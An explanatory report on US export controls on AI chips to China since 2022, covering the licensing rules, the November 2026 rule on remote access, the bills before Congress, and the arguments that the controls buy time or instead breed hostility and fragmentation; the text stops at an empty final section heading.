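# US chip export controls on China: their effects on technology decoupling, trade and living standards

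## How the chip controls work and how they have changed since 2022

US export controls on AI chips are Commerce Department rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The department can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so an export control is looser than a ban and easier to adjust. The first rules aimed at China as a whole date from October 2022 and targeted compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Since then two administrations have tightened the rules several times, left one major rule unenforced, reopened some sales and closed off other routes. By early December 2026 Congress was close to writing part of the policy into statute.

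### Why AI depends on a handful of suppliers

Training an AI model means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the model's output improves. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images for computer games, suit this work because they perform thousands of multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to this work. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids in one go. Each first-generation core carried out 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick of the chip's clock.

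The speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, so the newest chip is more than four times as fast as the best chip of three years before. A fixed performance limit therefore leaves a buyer further behind the newest chips each year. Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the processor) improved more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Memory now limits many AI tasks more than arithmetic does, and later US rules cover memory as well.

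Nvidia designs chips but has other companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories rely on. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the other critical chipmaking equipment, such as tools for etching and for depositing thin films. When the controls began, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, came almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American firms also led in the software that engineers use to lay out chips. No Chinese company could then match the leading supplier at any of these steps, so Washington could hold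 back China's entire chip industry by putting pressure on a few companies in a few friendly countries.

Export controls give the United States more leverage over chipmaking equipment than over chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The equipment is made in small lots and is heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, while chips are made by the million and are small enough to carry in a suitcase.

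### How a control operates

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues and enforces the chip export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts the bureau from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear comments before a rule takes effect, as the bureau noted in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. The bureau can therefore tighten or loosen controls on a multibillion-dollar trade overnight.

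A performance limit determines which chips the rules cover. The main measure is total processing performance, usually shortened to TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed but gets the same score, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. For the purposes of the controls, an advanced AI chip is one that exceeds the limits in force.

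A controlled chip needs an export licence, and the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse a licence unless the applicant can show grounds for an exception, while those using case-by-case review judge each application on its facts. Switching from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can therefore open a market without changing the list of controlled products.

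The Entity List restricts buyers rather than products. It names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, often including goods that other buyers can get without one. Officials use their judgement to decide whom to list, and agencies can disagree. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules.

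The controls apply to chips made in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule. US export law ordinarily covers goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. The rule extends it to foreign goods with no American parts if their maker used US technology or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC needs a US licence to ship a covered chip to a covered Chinese buyer, even if a Chinese engineer designed it.

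### From Huawei to the whole country, 2019–2024

The controls began with a single company, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, which the first Trump administration put on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed, because they contained too little American content to fall under US law. In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover those orders, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

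The Biden administration then applied the same technique to China as a whole. CSIS, drawing on the work of its analyst Gregory Allen, identified several aims of the October 2022 rules. They cut off high-end chips to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing. They blocked Western design tools and chipmaking equipment to keep China from producing such chips itself, and withheld Western components to keep it from building its own equipment. The rules also required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

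The 2022 limit covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and a link to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or above. Nvidia got around this limit by slowing the link without reducing the chips' processing performance, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The bureau closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule published in the Federal Register. It dropped the link condition and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon, to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. It also extended licensing to dozens of other countries and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

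Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. Its arithmetic speed is about 15 per cent of the H200's, which keeps it under the 2023 limits, but its memory bandwidth is over 80 per cent of the H200's. The H20 is poorly suited to training large models, but it runs them much better than its TPP suggests because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model runs.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List in a companion rule. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted their own equipment exports after a long American diplomatic effort. Without those restrictions, ASML and Tokyo Electron could have filled orders that American firms had to refuse.

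### A worldwide rule and a halted chip, 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate chip sales to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps on the amount of compute they could import, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The caps were meant partly to limit how much Chinese firms could get around the chip controls by using data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

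That same week, the bureau tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million chiplets, the component chips in its Ascend AI processors. CSIS reports that TSMC halted production as soon as it discovered the fraud. Under the new rule, a factory had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless the customer or the chip met specified conditions.

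The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. No replacement appeared for eighteen months. During that time, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Enforcing the rule might not have stopped all of this trade, because its caps might have allowed some of it.

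The administration both tightened and loosened its policy on direct sales during the same year. In March it blacklisted dozens of Chinese organisations. In April it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the rules, and sales stopped. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. No American company had previously agreed to pay a share of its revenue for export licences, and the arrangement's legality was uncertain because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

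### Licensed sales of the H200, 2026

After meeting President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026 the bureau put this into a rule, set out in the Federal Register. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X are under both limits, but Nvidia's following generation, Blackwell, is not.

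| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Position against the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,000 | Above the 2022 limit |
| H20 (2024) | 2,400 | 4,000 | Just below the 2023 limits; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 (2024) | 15,800 | 4,800 | Below the January 2026 ceilings |
| B200, Blackwell generation | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above the January 2026 ceilings |

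Under these conditions, an exporter had to certify that American customers would not face delays, that sales to China would not divert factory capacity from them, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half the amount it had shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own users and keep out prohibited parties. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States had to test samples from each shipment within the country.

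That last requirement also let the government collect a share of each sale without formally taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covered only exports from the United States, so chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where they were subject to a 25 per cent import tariff. Oddly, the rule also gave a Chinese firm a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur, because overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still faced a presumption of denial.

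Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the performance gap between the chips that US rules withheld and those open to restricted buyers shrank from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap narrowed by a factor of about 6.7, which is also the ratio of the H200's arithmetic speed to the H20's. The estimate compares single chips and does not measure how many a buyer could obtain, which soon became the binding constraint.

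The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted imports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

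Jensen Huang, Nvidia's long-time chief executive and the leading advocate of selling chips to China, resigned in mid-November. Nvidia (2026) announced his reinstatement on 23 November. The board's vote was unanimous, according to Orton (2026). Trump welcomed the decision and urged the company to continue investigating its own compliance with export controls.

### The rule on overseas data centres, November 2026

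The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule came on 16 November 2026 and dealt with remote access, which means renting the use of chips in another country's data centre instead of importing them. Export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology, so it is hard to apply to remote access. A Chinese developer who rents a server in Johor, for example, never takes possession of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore regulates the supply of chips to the data centre, according to whom the data centre serves.

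Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s (at 15,800 each) or 330 Blackwell B200s. This threshold is low, since the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators cannot stay under it by spreading a customer across several sites, because the bureau adds together data centres that share workloads over a network. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either, because the usual exemption for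 foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their existing chips are already abroad, so the penalty would affect later shipments. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of these existing arrangements contestable. Operators have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, on the ground that they pose less of a security threat.

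A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion, or onward transfer to China, higher than normal. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company that files them can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centre while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

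The rule also narrowed the ways chip factories can clear customers under the 2025 checks, and it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. But according to Morrison Foerster, the bureau restored the earlier licence requirements for many other countries and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI.) Officials published the rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would have a much bigger impact on China than adding a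 single company to the Entity List.

### Legislation before Congress

Regulators can change the controls overnight and can also reverse those changes, and members of both parties want to remove some of that discretion. Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, gave it on 3 December, the day Huang testified before Scott's committee.

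Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission.

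A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Blackwell sales to China already face a presumption of denial, so the bill would have little effect on those sales at first. But for a year and a half, it would stop a president from agreeing to them in a negotiation.

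### Decoupling, fragmentation and the policies around the controls

In the debate about the controls' effects, technology decoupling means the separation of two countries' technology supply chains, research, standards and markets. Fragmentation means the division of the world economy into blocs that trade and share technology less with each other. Both are matters of degree, and two countries can decouple without causing much fragmentation, for example if China replaces American chips with its own while both countries keep trading with everyone else. The November 2026 rule puts more pressure on third countries than most earlier rules did, because a Malaysian data centre, for example, may now have to choose between Chinese customers and a steady supply of American chips.

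The chip controls are a narrow part of the economic conflict between the United States and China. Tariffs cover thousands of product lines. The United States began its current round of tariffs against China in 2018, and in April 2025 it raised the rate on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent before cutting it the next month. Since January 2025 it has also barred US investors from financing certain Chinese firms in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. China has its own measures, including controls on mineral exports. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 is legally a tariff, but in practice it is a condition of an export licence.

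Chinese industrial policy is the hardest of these to separate from the controls, because both target the chip industry. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and the next year published its Made in China 2025 plan, which called for self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing. Both came before Huawei's listing. CSIS describes China as "doubling down" on subsidies that already existed, and a new Chinese chip factory in 2024 may result partly from the old plan and partly from the American rules. Timing and product lists give some help in identifying the effects of the controls. These effects should appear first in the goods and companies that the rules name, and only after the rules named them, so a fall in trade that also covers furniture and soybeans has another cause.

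## The case that controls buy valuable time

Supporters of the chip controls argue that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, takes enormous amounts of compute, and that the United States and its allies control the supply. If they withhold it, Chinese developers train fewer and weaker models, finish them later and serve fewer users. The United States can use the time gained to strengthen its armed forces and computer security and to make AI safer. Withholding chips would achieve little if clever engineering could replace them, or if the United States did not use the extra time.

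### Why supporters focus on compute

Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in the Biden White House, said in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that when they designed the chip controls, officials expected the "scaling laws" to hold. These laws describe the tendency of AI models to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Some officials were certain the laws would hold, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility. All of them judged that the controls would be worthwhile either way, which is true only if the controls cost the United States little. They issued the rules a month before ChatGPT came out.

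Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, illustrated the scaling laws with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. An improvement that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40 per cent model to $5 million. Amodei argues that developers spend such savings on better models. On these numbers, a lab with a tenth of its rival's budget scores 20 points lower. If both labs adopt the improvement, their scores rise by about six points each and the gap stays at 20.

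Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for competition between the United States and China, argues that finding better ideas takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. A lab short of chips would therefore find it harder to catch up with its rivals through better ideas. As AI models do more of the research, a lab with more chips can assign more models to it.

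McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and clearly trails only in hardware. The compute used for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that rate continued for three years, a frontier run would need 74 times as much compute as at the start, while a country that doubled its supply every year would have only eight times as much.

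### How denial is supposed to work

The limits on finished chips reduce China's supply directly, but McGuire calls the limits on chipmaking equipment the foundation of the policy.

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, describes what might have happened without American pressure on the Netherlands. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western firms would then have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down their profits. The sale was blocked, but the rest is Miller's estimate of how a state-backed company would have used the machines.

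Every additional user of a finished model also adds to the demand for chips. A 2026 Asia Society essay, which calls the controls a "technology siege", bases its argument mainly on this demand. It accepts that Chinese labs have built competitive models with relatively little compute, but argues that they struggle to serve them to the world. Zhipu AI, for example, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the earlier daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. The essay argues that selling China chips, even older ones, helps its companies win customers from the Gulf to Latin America and frees Huawei's scarce chips for export.

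Miller cites media reports suggesting that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be sitting unused, partly because state-owned companies had built data centres and run them badly. A good lab can still be desperate for chips while others in the country waste them, but then the controls are not the only cause of the shortage.

### What the time is for

Amodei makes the most sweeping military claim. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The comparison assumes that AI will soon become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

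Other supporters point to existing uses of AI. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, warned in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) that China could sell AI-enabled drone swarms to Iran. These examples involve models that China already has, so delaying its progress at the frontier would limit only future systems.

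Even a lead of a few months is useful in cyber security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

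The safety argument is that a comfortable lead over China would let American companies test a model properly before releasing it, and let the government regulate without fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology, and practically nothing would restrain them. Cutting off China's supply of chips "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", he told Axios in early 2026.

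But American labs also race one another, and a lead over China does not slow that race. To address this, Amodei wants a US law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. The safety case for the controls is therefore much weaker without such a law. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends.

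Supporters differ over how long the delay has to last. Mallaby recalled the head of a major AI lab saying that the controls needed to slow China for only three or four years, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the prospect of self-improving AI as central to the current debate. McGuire says the Biden team never relied on that prospect and wanted the largest lead it could get.

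The difference matters because AI forecasts slip, and each year of delay gives Chinese chipmakers another year to catch up. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), a critical newsletter essay, notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's later paper looks ahead to 2028.

### Why one good Chinese model does not settle the question

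The controls are meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress, not to end it, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank. By that standard, an excellent Chinese model doesn't mean the controls have failed if it arrived later or cost more than it would have without them.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 challenged this reasoning because the model came close to leading American systems. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was not yet badly short of compute, since it reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He judged R1's underlying model to be about level with American models seven to ten months older. He also thought its low training cost was normal. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling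 about fourfold a year, and he put the model at least a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so he would have expected it to cost about one-eighth as much to train as its American counterparts.

McGuire expects the controls to have a greater effect over time, because a lab with tens of thousands of chips can keep up with rivals that use similar numbers, but not with rivals that use millions. Miller is less sure. He concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking and had kept Chinese firms out of the market for AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

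Saying that the controls need more time can become an excuse. If supporters take weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work, and strong ones only as evidence that the controls need more time, no result could count against the policy. Supporters avoid this problem only if they predict how scarce chips will become and how far Chinese models will fall behind, as several have done.

### Answers to the critics

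Critics say the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. FDD and the Asia Society essay reply that this drive began in 2014, before the controls. The essay adds that the controls forced Chinese companies onto inferior hardware just as AI took off. The timing shows that Washington did not create China's ambition, but the controls may still have affected its pace. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter rules reduce access in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development.

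Supporters say that chipmakers can make up for lost sales to China by selling to other buyers. McGuire notes that every American AI company complains of a chip shortage, and that AI chips use so much memory that phones and computers have become more expensive. During such a shortage, each chip sold to China is one fewer for American customers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2026 that the controls do not seem to be doing Nvidia material harm. This argument holds only while demand exceeds supply, because in a slump the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more.

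Smuggling is the hardest objection. FDD argues that a black market proves the controls restrict supply, since nobody pays a large markup for something they can buy freely. It also argues that smugglers cannot provide the steady, uniform supply that a big training run needs. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

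Later evidence casts doubt on both claims. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips.

Supporters conclude that the government should enforce the rules better rather than repeal them. The Asia Society essay cites Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged its co-founder and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The compliance system depends on paper declarations, and smugglers can defeat it by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse. The essay therefore backs the Chip Security Act's location checks, which would make existing rules harder to evade without restricting more products. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told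 The Cipher Brief that such checks could make smuggling negligible.

Mallaby raised a different objection, that by treating China as the adversary, Washington may have lost a partner in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that Chinese officials regard arms control as a trick that helped America defeat the Soviet Union, and would not have cooperated in good faith. He still sees room for narrow technical cooperation, like the quiet American work with Moscow on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Mallaby, who had just returned from China, said researchers and company heads there were more interested in AI safety than McGuire's account implies.

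### Where supporters disagree

Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he backs the MATCH and AI Overwatch bills as a first step. Although Miller has doubts about the effect on models, he opposed the decision to allow H200 sales in the Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* (2025). David Feith, also of the Hudson Institute, notes that the Trump administration's own AI plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced compute to adversaries, and that its later approval of H20 and H200 sales did the reverse.

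Moolenaar's 2025 proposal would have let China buy chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, as long as its total AI compute stayed at or below 10 per cent of America's. The aim was to keep China dependent on American hardware. FDD thinks that is impossible, because Beijing treats access to American chips as temporary and would use them while it built replacements. In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, which would write an objective standard for chip sales to China into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026).

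### What the argument predicts

If supporters are right, China should stay short of computing power, its models should fall further behind as the controls tighten, and its own chips should remain scarcer and more expensive than American ones. McGuire and Anthropic have made forecasts specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting shortage of compute | By 2027 or 2028 China may lack the domestic compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time (McGuire) | A Chinese lab trains a frontier model at home on Chinese chips |
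| Widening capability gap | A US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, up from "at least several months" in May 2026, if Washington closes the loopholes (Anthropic) | The gap stays at a few months despite strict enforcement |
| Costly, scarce Chinese chips | Huawei makes about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions (McGuire) | Huawei's share rises, or it exports AI chips in volume |

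The first two predictions could come true for reasons other than the controls. Beijing's own limits on imports of licensed American chips may cause part of any shortage, although McGuire dismissed an earlier refusal of H20s as almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

The capability gap also depends on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington is now trying to stop Chinese labs from doing this with American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and attributes the threat partly to the export controls and partly to the crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed. Huawei's chip output is a clearer test of those rules, because distillation does not help manufacture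 chips.

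## The case that controls breed hostility and make the world poorer

Critics of the chip controls say they make China more hostile and less willing to cooperate on AI risks. They also say the controls push the world economy towards fragmentation, with each bloc paying to build what the other already has. Finally, they say the controls are futile in the long run, because Chinese companies find substitutes and the harm outlasts the benefit. Many critics hold all three views, but each could be true without the others.

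### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side feel less safe. Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling*, explain it with two neighbours. One buys a gun for self-defence. The other cannot be sure why and buys one too, so the first has more to fear. Governments have no higher authority to protect them or enforce promises, so two countries that both want peace can still end up in an arms race.

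Lim and Ferguson applied the idea to chips in their account of the events of 2019. China imported about 90 per cent of the chips it needed, and in 2016 Xi had called foreign control of core technology the country's "greatest hidden danger". Beijing tried to end this dependence through subsidies, foreign acquisitions and, Washington alleged, industrial espionage. Washington saw this as a threat, so it blocked acquisitions and cut off companies such as Huawei. This gave Beijing even more reason to want its own chips, and it stepped up its efforts, which alarmed Washington again.

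The same AI chip can serve a hospital or an army, so Beijing cannot tell from a rule's text whether Washington wants to weaken China's armed forces or its whole economy. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls look like an attempt to slow China's growth, because Beijing plans to spread AI through 90 per cent of its economy by 2030. He thinks this strengthens the Chinese hardliners who want to decouple.

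The phrase in Triolo's title comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who promised strict controls on a small number of technologies. The number of restricted companies has grown quickly since then. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts 264 Chinese additions to the Entity List in 2024, up from an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018. Many of the newer additions had helped Russia get around export controls, so the increase partly reflects the war in Ukraine.

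The security dilemma assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake. Some supporters of the controls want more than safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an earlier essay by Triolo, cites a 2024 proposal by Amodei for democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and make it in their adversaries' interest to stop competing. A Chinese official who understood that proposal correctly could feel threatened by it.

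### How hostility could get in the way of AI safety

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the rule on overseas data centres on 17 November 2026, the day after its release. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and an unjustified attempt to suppress Chinese high technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Both ministries represent the country the policy targets, and the Commerce Ministry runs China's own export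 controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

Some writers on AI safety worry that this hostility makes an agreement less likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that both hold back, but will do so itself only if it trusts the other to do the same.

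A hypothetical example shows why trust matters. Suppose a government gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back.

Value of holding back = 4p

Value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds, so a new chip rule that lowers Beijing's trust from 70 to 60 per cent tips China into racing. But if racing alone were worth 5 points, racing would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back at any level of trust. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a hostile act would do no damage, because neither side would have held back anyway.

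Katzke and Futerman think a race would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, so even the winner could do badly. McGuire's view that China would not have negotiated in good faith fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sees the commercial contest as a trust dilemma and the military one as closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each country can reward cooperation and punish its absence, provided they keep talking. Graylin argues that closing diplomatic channels over chips also prevents talks about safety.

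Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make joint work on safety much harder. They see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. They mainly criticize the belief that a race is under way, rather than the chip rules. They see the approval of H200 sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

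The controls might make a deal with China less likely even if they worked perfectly. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, argues that China is unlikely to accept an agreement that leaves it permanently behind. The further ahead the United States is, the more it would have to give up in a deal between equals, and the harder that deal would be to sell to Americans. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues, against Amodei, that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. It is also plausible that a larger American lead would make a deal more likely, since a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to negotiate an end to it.

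Triolo's Cairo Review essay raises the possibility of war over Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to build human-level AI with Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. This is speculation, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous.

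### Why fragmentation would make people poorer

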